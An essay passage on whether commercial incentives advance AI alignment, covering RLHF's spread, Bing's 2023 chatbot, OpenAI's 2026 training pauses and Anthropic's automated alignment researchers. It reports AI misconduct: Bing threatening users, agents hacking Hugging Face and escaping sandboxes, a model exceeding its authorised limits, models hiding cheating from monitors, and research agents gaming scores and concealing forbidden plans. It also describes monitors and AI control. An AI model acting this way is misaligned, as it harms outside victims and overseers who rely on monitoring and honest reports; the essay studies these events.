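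The defenders estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critics estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected the new money to go more directly to building such systems. They were even more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race and would make regulation harder.

The defenders and critics never agreed about what would have happened without the safety researchers. The defenders thought OpenAI's product builders would have adopted RLHF, or something equally good, once it mattered commercially. The critics replied that the product builders had safety motives too. They wanted to see examples of RLHF teams at companies with no connection to the researchers who had promoted it.

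The commercial incentive exists on both accounts, but it is weaker if the defenders are right. If good examples are enough to make a successful chatbot, a developer still has to teach its model to carry out requests, but it can stop at the cheapest method customers will accept. In that case, companies adopt RLHF because it is somewhat better, and one in a hurry may leave it out.

### The Bing chatbot

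In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4. The model was more powerful than ChatGPT's, but in long conversations it repeated itself, quarrelled with users and sometimes threatened them. Some observers guessed that Microsoft had tuned it on sample conversations and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Microsoft had been rushing to release it before Google's rival product, and OpenAI might not have shared its training data. A Microsoft manager's description of the safety work covered fine-tuning, filters and simulated attacks but didn't mention reinforcement learning.

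To the critics in the ChatGPT dispute, Bing looked like the experiment they needed, because Microsoft had used a better model with the next-best training method and the result was hardly fit to sell. Bing also suggested why the defenders had seen only modest differences between the two versions of GPT-3. RLHF might do little for a typical answer but a great deal for the worst ones, and a company's reputation depends heavily on its worst answers because those are the ones people share.

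But the training method was only a guess. An essay in Communications of the ACM suggested instead that Microsoft might have added an existing RLHF system to the new model and found that it didn't work. If so, Bing is evidence that RLHF can fail when a developer moves it to a different model. The essay also discussed simpler explanations, including that Microsoft had switched off a filter to learn what could go wrong, or had relied on written instructions to control the chatbot.

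Bing differed in other ways too. Even some older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Bing did, so Microsoft may have used poor examples. Bing could also search the web, where it found articles about its own strange behaviour and brought them into its next conversation. These differences make Bing weak evidence about how much RLHF is worth.

Microsoft's chatbot launch is better evidence about how companies behave under pressure. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. Microsoft went ahead, and according to one of its managers, a year of trials in India and other countries had produced no complaints of this kind. After the public launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, which the manager called the fastest fix but not the best one. It later introduced differently trained versions. Customers' reactions forced Microsoft to make the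 chatbot behave better, but only after release.

### Why a willing company still makes few safety changes

Even a company that wants to make its models safer can't make every change that would help. Rohin Shah, who argued in 2019 that developers would fix problems as they appeared, now leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. He described this difficulty to Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025.

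Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of parameters for each version of Gemini, its main model. That model must follow instructions, behave safely, run quickly and work in many languages. Shah guesses that there are about a hundred such requirements. A change that improves one can unexpectedly harm others.

If a safety change has a 1% chance of harming each of 100 other requirements, and these chances are independent, the probability that it harms at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the team makes ten such changes at once, some damage is almost certain, and the team must work out which change caused it. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and any pair may cause a fault that neither change would cause alone. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a failure of this type.

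The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah says his team already has plenty of ideas and the hard part is putting them into the product. Over the previous year or two, he says, the team had begun to need more people who would do the obvious thing and get it into Gemini, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and publish a paper about it. Filters outside the model are easier to update because they don't change its parameters, but they can't solve every problem.

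Shah tells outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic, not hostile. He thinks they do care, and points out that DeepMind paid for a team working on the safety of advanced AI long before it had to. But everyone there is busy, so a researcher who wants a company to adopt a method should explain exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else the company needs.

Even a safety method with no measurable alignment tax uses engineers' time and takes up one of the few places for changes in the next model. If a windfall could fill the same place, the company will probably choose the windfall, and the safety method may wait for several versions even though nobody objects to it.

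Shah is describing his own employer, Google DeepMind, but says he speaks only for himself. His account explains why good ideas move slowly, but not how a company decides which requirements can delay a launch. Managers could give safety more places and accept a slower or less fluent model. Shah says the company refuses to launch a model that does badly enough on tests for present-day harms, such as helping someone write a suicide note. So some safety requirements are firm, but they concern failures that the public would quickly recognise.

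He considers those tests especially important because a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot from one version to the next. Capability grows fairly smoothly with computing power and labour, while bad behaviour may depend on small details of the later training. A developer who extends a well-behaved early system can't assume the next version will behave as well.

### Computing power for alignment

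In July 2023 OpenAI tried to protect alignment work from this competition for resources. It set up the Superalignment team, gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. OpenAI was planning ahead, since such systems didn't exist yet.

The team lasted less than a year. Both of its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Former staff told reporters that the company had never provided anything close to the share it had promised.

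The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and would not grow as the company secured more. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, the promised amount would be 4% of the new total. The company was apparently unwilling to give even that much to a project without a product.

OpenAI also disbanded a separate mission alignment team that it had set up in September 2024. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that the team's members had moved to other roles and that its leader had become the company's "chief futurist". A company can continue alignment work without a team of that name, so the closure alone doesn't prove that the work stopped, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much OpenAI is spending on it.

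Shah doubts that public promises of this kind bind a company. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says that a company that wants to escape a commitment will do so, and he cites Anthropic's softening of its scaling policy as an example. He also thinks that some promises should be broken. Two or three years earlier, many researchers had wanted to add alignment papers to the pretraining data so that models would be better at alignment research. Opinion has since turned against this, because the papers might teach a model how a malicious AI behaves or how developers plan to catch one. A company that had committed to adding the papers would now be doing the wrong thing.

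That is a reasonable objection to promising a particular technique. It is less convincing against a promise of computing power, which researchers can redirect when their ideas change. Shah would rather rely on outside auditors with enough access and time to understand what a company actually does.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI gave up more in 2026, when its systems began to cause trouble outside the company. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its most advanced models, including some for a model called Astra, for two weeks. Both OpenAI and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, linked the pause to the attack. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems, restrict their access to networks, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning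 runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

The restrictions also affected models that had finished training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed each case before letting the work continue.

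OpenAI also acted partly from foresight. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after internal tests, the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. It added safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Astra hadn't caused a new incident, although the company had just seen what less carefully contained agents could do. In its August announcement, OpenAI said that a significant number of jobs remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and that it was prioritizing safety and alignment work.

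The first pause followed directly from the Hugging Face attack, which is a simpler explanation for it than political pressure, though that pressure was growing at the same time. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on a US congressman's website, describes lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Pausing voluntarily may have looked better than waiting for Congress to act.

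Anthropic also showed restraint after incidents. After disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, it halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. None of these is alignment in the narrow sense, and business customers want all three, so the move could have paid for itself.

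OpenAI's August repairs didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had repaired the faults, and that none of the routes would have let agents reach the internet easily while hiding from its monitors.

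One of the faults was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had known the fault was a security risk, and no new version had come out. Safety testing at one company therefore helped protect many others. OpenAI could hardly have expected revenue from this when it decided to pause.

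The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. These findings support Shah's preference for outside auditors over promises.

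The summer pause lasted two weeks and covered only part of OpenAI's training. With the 11-day autumn pause, the total was less than a month, and even defenders of RLHF thought that releasing ChatGPT might have sped up the whole industry by that much. The pauses show that a leading developer will stop profitable work when its systems attack somebody else's, even though the victims aren't its customers, but not that it would stop for a danger that hadn't yet produced an incident.

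OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of foresight. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but press reports in late September said it had cancelled the release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted before any customer could complain, though the September escape was only days old and must have made the test results harder to ignore.

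OpenAI shelved a finished model, which costs far more than delaying a training run, because of a failure of alignment in the narrow sense. But OpenAI's tests could detect that failure, and business customers would care about it, since few of them want an agent that exceeds its instructions inside their own systems. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back.

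## Using the early system for research

A developer can also use an early system for its own research. If people can align the system well enough to trust its research, it could help with the alignment problems they haven't solved. But a model that can design and run an alignment experiment can usually do the same for a capability experiment, so it may speed up both kinds of work. Whether alignment advances faster or slower than capability then depends on how the developer divides the system's time and how good its work is in each field.

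### The plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI committed to using AI for alignment research three months before it released ChatGPT. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described three steps. Researchers would first train models on human feedback, as they had with InstructGPT. Because that works only while people can judge the answers, they would next train models to help people judge, for example by pointing out flaws in another model's work. Finally, they would train models to do alignment research.

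OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would be very difficult. It aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can. People would gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it, and each generation of systems would help align the next.

An early system might be enough for alignment research, because it would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields. OpenAI expected such a system to be easier to align than one much smarter than people. Language models also seemed fairly safe to start with, since they had absorbed a lot about human values from the internet, didn't pursue goals of their own, and could do research without unrestricted internet access. The last two points now look weaker, because developers train models to act as agents on long tasks, and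 OpenAI's agents have escaped from restricted environments more than once.

The plan depends heavily on OpenAI's belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". The company had some evidence that AI could help with evaluation. When a model wrote critical comments on summaries, people found 50% more flaws on average, and the comments helped even with summaries deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. Still, a reviewer who finds four out of ten flaws alone would find six with that much help and miss four. OpenAI also warned that an assistant's biases could distort the evaluation, and that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use.

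The plan gives a developer a new commercial reason to care about alignment, because the developer becomes its own customer. A research assistant that fakes its results wastes the company's time and computing power. But like other customers, the company will pay to fix only the faults it notices.

### How the balance could shift

Suppose a developer devotes a share s of its research effort to alignment and the rest to capability. AI multiplies the progress from each unit of effort by m_a in alignment and by m_c in capability. Then

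alignment progress ÷ capability progress = s·m_a / ((1 − s)·m_c)

Progress in alignment and progress in capability have no common unit, so the size of the ratio between them means little, but changes in the ratio show which field is gaining on the other.

If s is 10% and AI doesn't help with either field, the ratio is 1 to 9. If AI speeds up both fields tenfold, the ratio is still 1 to 9, but ten years of progress take one year. That leaves much less time for anything AI doesn't speed up, such as passing laws or watching how a system behaves over months of use.

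If AI speeds up capability research fourfold and alignment research only twofold, the ratio falls to 0.2 to 3.6, or 1 to 18. To restore it, the developer must raise s to about 18%, slightly less than the 20% of computing power that OpenAI once pledged to its Superalignment team. On these numbers, capability progress would then be only 9% slower than if s had stayed at 10%, and still more than three and a half times as fast as before AI helped.

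Nate Soares thought that keeping the old balance between alignment and capability would be fatal. Keeping it also requires the developer to know when alignment has fallen behind, and therefore how much of the apparent progress in alignment is real.

### Whether alignment research would keep pace

Rohin Shah expects AI to speed up alignment and capability research by similar amounts. He told Wiblin that alignment researchers can look at what goes wrong in current models, forecast what will go wrong in the next few, and use ordinary machine-learning experiments to fix those problems. Capability researchers work in much the same way, so an AI that greatly speeds up their work should do the same for alignment research, as long as the company is willing to give it the computing power. Shah thinks the two kinds of research differ more today than they will when AI can automate them.

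Many critics of OpenAI's plan doubt that companies will be willing to use an early system for alignment research. Companies already put far more into capability than alignment, and one that holds back could lose its lead to a rival a few months behind. A system that could speed up alignment research might also help cure diseases, so the public might want it used for that and want a stronger version soon. Capability work can also look like alignment work. A researcher whose assistant has doubled the pace of alignment research can justify building a slightly larger one by arguing that it would increase the pace tenfold.

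Even a generous share of effort may achieve less than it seems, because alignment results are harder to check. A bad idea for improving capability usually leads to a poor test score, whereas a bad alignment idea may lead to an excellent one. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, the model kept cheating but the monitor could no longer see it. Suppose AI speeds up both fields fourfold, but half of the alignment results are wrong and nobody notices. Then m_a is really 2, and the ratio has fallen to 1 to 18. The developer thinks it is still 1 to 9 and sees no reason to raise s.

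An assistant could make honest mistakes, but a misaligned one might also do careless work where people can't check it, or leave a flaw in its successor's training. Shah expects Google DeepMind to rely on AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is misaligned. In one version, developed by Redwood Research, a weaker, trusted model monitors a stronger, untrusted one. The developer can also read the stronger model's chain of thought, and in December 2025 Shah's median guess was that this would remain useful for another four or five years. These methods are better at preventing sabotage than at getting a model's best work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

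Shah's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that people can already measure. If the faults of much stronger systems resemble today's, automated experiments should help a lot. But if understanding them takes new theory, or if they appear only after weeks of work, AI may speed up capability research before alignment research.

Shah is less hopeful about governance, by which he means the work of governments and other institutions. It requires different skills from technical research, and he suspects that the people who do it will be less eager to use AI. If he had to change careers, one of the two things he would do is develop ways to speed up governance.

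### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have tested the plan on faults that are easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten faults in small models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault they kept one test hidden from the agents, to find out whether a correction would work on unfamiliar material:

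| Fault | What the model does wrong | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | False premises over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is reading | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage | New text adventure games |
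| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets people's demographic group shape what it writes | New occupations, in scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European data law |
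| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | Games in which rewards conflict with ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method in a short paper, and another copy of Claude checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read and reuse one another's work, but the rules forbade training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

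Chen and colleagues scored each test by how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests. For three tests, that is the cube root of the product of the three shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero overall. An agent therefore couldn't do well by correcting a fault in one setting and ignoring the others.

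Scores rose for all ten faults, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvements carried over when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held up in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations, in which another model invented new situations to bring out the fault. But when the agents had only one test to work against, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. People had chosen and validated the tests, so the agents' success depended a good deal on human work.

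The corrections also had an alignment tax, meaning that they weakened some of the models' other abilities. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, with 200 to 300 questions in each. According to the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. General knowledge held steady or improved for eight of the ten faults. Instruction following got worse for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the correction for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

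Although each drop was small enough to be chance, all ten results fell, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the methods had no real effect and the results were independent. Some of the results shared a starting model, so the true probability is higher, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation. Customers would notice it, because InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions made it worth buying.

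### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same tests. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

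The comparison favored the agents in two ways. They could run an experiment, see the result and try again, whereas the people submitted an idea and couldn't improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas.

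A fairer test of human guidance was to give the agents a human idea as a starting point. In 30 such runs, they did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Human ideas may still help in other fields, but for these faults the agents seemed to get enough ideas from the published literature.

Cost is a better reason to take the agents seriously. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the processors used for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. For faults with good tests, a developer can therefore buy far more attempts from agents than from people, and m_a could be large.

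Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate a test or concealed a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, made the final judgment on suspected cheating, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

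Another experiment came closer to OpenAI's original plan, in which each system helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten faults, using only about 2,400 training examples from Claude Sonnet 5. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. The result is impressive, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 was also working directly to improve scores on this audit, while Anthropic's full training has to cover many other situations.

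Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. An agent can't work on a fault that has no test, and some dangerous faults may be so minor in weak models that nobody has built a test for them. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. The researchers worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the ratio model, m_a would be high for familiar faults and lower for those that matter most in stronger systems.

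### How much research AI already leads

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

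Claude might lead many routine tasks and few of the important ones, so its share of the work doesn't measure speed. The 26% also covers all research and development, so it can't show by itself whether alignment researchers benefit as much as their colleagues. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that laboratories have no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky.

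OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human help. The milestone shows what the system can do, but not how much faster OpenAI's research has become or how much of the system's time goes to alignment. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company wants it to advance both "deep learning and alignment".

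After 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

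In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported much larger gains, estimating that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. A gain like that needn't speed up the company by as much. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster and half to waiting for experiments to finish, the project would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The employees may also have overestimated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double once people worked about five times as fast, so a real twelvefold gain should have had a bigger effect than METR found. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and in May it had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing (METR, 2026).

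Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

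People disagree about what a doubling implies. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully build their own successors less than a year away. Shah expected a more gradual process, over several years, because the first automated researchers would be expensive and most current AI is still a tool that makes people more productive. METR's finding that Anthropic uses AI mainly for assistance fits his account. But Shah also thought in December 2025 that progress still looked steady, while METR's figures suggest it had already begun to speed up.

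METR measured capability progress, so its result is an estimate of m_c but not of m_a. If m_c is now 2 and s is constant, alignment research must also have doubled its pace for the ratio to stay the same. If alignment research hasn't sped up at all, the ratio has halved.

Anthropic has published a rough measure of s. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, it devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety. For research that AI itself was driving, the share was about 12%. If computing power measured effort, and AI sped up both fields equally, these shares would give ratios of about 1 to 16 and 1 to 7. Safety's share was larger in AI-driven research, at least that week, but about 88% of the computing power for that research still went to other work. This fits the critics' prediction that companies would use AI researchers mainly for capability.

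One week is a small sample, though, and computing power is a poor measure of effort. Safety research can take a lot of people's time and little computing, so the true share of effort may be higher. But "safety" may include work that isn't alignment research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", while the other reports call it safety work.

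The difference could matter because Anthropic has a lot to monitor. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time, and an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This monitoring helps keep today's agents under control, but it doesn't by itself make the next model better aligned. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators track these measurements, and they could find out how much of the computing power goes to monitoring and how much to alignment.

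## How training methods reach other developers

Competition can spread the benefits of an alignment method only if more than one company uses it. The third claim of the hopeful argument is that rivals copy such methods, but first they have to learn how the methods work. They can read papers, hire people, download code and data, start from a published model, train on the answers of a rival's model, or hear that something works and reinvent it. The route they take affects what they end up with.

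### What a rival gets from each channel

Developers can learn what to build from a published paper. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, published the loss function for InstructGPT's reward model and the number of prompts used to train it. But papers usually leave out most of the attempts that failed, so readers have to use computing power to find out what works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have less reason to do so if they could look up what works.

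People who change employers bring unwritten knowledge, such as which settings make training unstable. When OpenAI began its work on human feedback in 2017, Dario Amodei persuaded the project's lead researcher to start with judgments from real people instead of simulated ones. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which also used human feedback to train its assistant. Such moves help leading companies as well as those behind them. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, while others leave universities for laboratories with far more computing power.

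Shared code and preference data (labellers' comparisons of answers) save other developers work. In 2022 Anthropic published about 170,000 such comparisons from its work on a helpful and harmless assistant. A developer that trains on them avoids paying labellers and also adopts the original labellers' ideas of what is helpful and harmless, though it can still leave out the harmlessness comparisons.

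Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A developer who does so gets whatever alignment the training produced but doesn't learn how to produce it again. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, copies behaviour only on the kinds of prompts the copier chooses to send.

Sometimes a rival needs only to learn that something is possible. In May 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy ran one even faster 46 days later. Epoch AI suggests that AI has "four minute mile" effects too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek published its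 own reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 used perhaps a tenth as much computing power, though that comparison relies on Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1.

News of a training method spreads best when anyone can see its results. Every rival could try ChatGPT for free and see what RLHF could do. Rivals can't tell by trying a model whether it behaves well when nobody is checking, so they will probably hear of a method that makes it do so only if its developer publishes the results, as Anthropic did with inoculation prompting.

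### How RLHF spread

Before 2017, many machine-learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that used about 900 comparisons by human judges to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI then took more than two years to publish a version for language models. A mid-2017 prototype used an older type of language model and didn't look promising enough to expand. The lead researcher had hoped to finish a better version in the first half of 2018, but the team had to build much of the software while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

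| Date | Step | Lag | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind train simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons | – | – |
| September 2019 | OpenAI applies the method to GPT-2 | 27 months after the 2017 paper | Work inside OpenAI |
| September 2020 | OpenAI uses it to improve summaries | 39 months after the 2017 paper | Work inside OpenAI |
| March 2022 | OpenAI describes InstructGPT | 57 months after the 2017 paper | Work inside OpenAI |
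| April 2022 | Anthropic describes its assistant | 1 month after InstructGPT | Staff from OpenAI |
| September 2022 | DeepMind describes Sparrow, a chatbot | 6 months after InstructGPT | Joint research and staff |
| May 2023 | Stanford researchers publish direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler substitute | 14 months after InstructGPT | Published papers |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2-Chat with open weights | 16 months after InstructGPT | Papers and shared preference data |
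| September 2023 | Alibaba describes RLHF for its Qwen chat models | 18 months after InstructGPT | Probably papers |
| October 2023 | Hugging Face releases Zephyr, trained with DPO | 5 months after DPO | Papers, an open-weight model and AI-written data |
| December 2023 | Google describes RLHF for Gemini | 21 months after InstructGPT | Several, including DeepMind's own work |
| January 2024 | DeepSeek describes a chat model trained with DPO | 8 months after DPO | Published paper |

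These are the dates when developers described their work. A company can use a method long before it says so, so most of the lags are upper limits. Google's 21 months is a particularly poor guide because DeepMind, which has the same parent company, had published a chatbot trained with RLHF more than a year earlier.

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and some had helped develop the method there, so the company's one-month lag doesn't show that it copied the method from OpenAI's paper in that time. DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper and had hired Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger team for fine-tuning language models in 2018 and later helped build Sparrow. Anthropic and DeepMind published within six months of InstructGPT, whereas Meta and Alibaba took well over a year. We would expect this pattern if people carry much of the knowledge with them, but four companies are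 too few to prove it. The companies also had different commercial reasons to hurry, especially after ChatGPT.

Meta, a late adopter, took the technique, data and a lesson about safety from published work. It collected more than a million comparisons of its own, but it first trained its reward models on data published by others, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cited Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and trained a separate reward model for each.

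### Doing without a reward model

DPO made the method much easier to copy. The multiplying rule for RLHF gives an answer's new probability from its starting probability and its reward. The Stanford researchers used the rule in reverse. If a model's new and old probabilities for an answer are p_new and p_old, the reward that would explain the change is

reward = β log(p_new / p_old) + a constant for the prompt

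The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. A developer can therefore put these implied rewards straight into the loss and train the language model on the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(β log(p_new / p_old) for the preferred answer − β log(p_new / p_old) for the rejected answer)

Suppose β is 1 and both answers start with a probability of 10%. Before training, the implied rewards are equal, so the formula gives the labeller's choice a probability of 50%. If training raises the preferred answer to 20% and lowers the rejected one to 5%, the probability of the labeller's choice rises to 80%.

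DPO removed most of the engineering by dropping the reward model. Reinforcement learning with PPO usually involves four models: the one in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The model in training also has to keep writing new answers for the reward model to score. This setup takes a lot of memory and can fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. DPO needs only the model in training and the frozen copy, and it learns from a fixed set of answers. Implementing it is much like ordinary fine-tuning, which many more people know how to do. Hugging Face added DPO to a free software library that already included PPO, so a small team didn't have to write either from scratch.

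The drawback of this simplicity is that the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 8% and the rejected one from 10% to 2%, the formula again gives 80%, although the good answer has become rarer. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. A reward model could score those answers as they appeared, however imperfectly, but basic DPO doesn't evaluate them. Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Large companies have also found DPO worth using despite this drawback. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, after finding that it took less computing power than PPO for large models and produced better results.

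Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, shows how easy it had become by October 2023 to adopt other developers' training methods. Hugging Face fine-tuned an open-weight model from Mistral AI on conversations that ChatGPT had written, then applied DPO to answers that GPT-4 had rated. The training took a few hours, and Hugging Face didn't have to hire labellers to rank answers.

### How GPT-3-like models spread

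Copying a method takes few resources if a developer already has a model to use it on. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, looked at how developers obtain the model. He examined nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design and at least 10²³ calculations in training. The other two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons.

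Cottier found that how long other developers lagged behind GPT-3 depended on what counted as catching up. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. But nobody succeeded in deliberately replicating GPT-3 until 23 months after its publication, when Meta produced OPT-175B and gave approved researchers access to its weights. Anyone following only publications would have thought DeepMind slower than it was, because Cottier estimates that it delayed the Gopher paper by about nine months.

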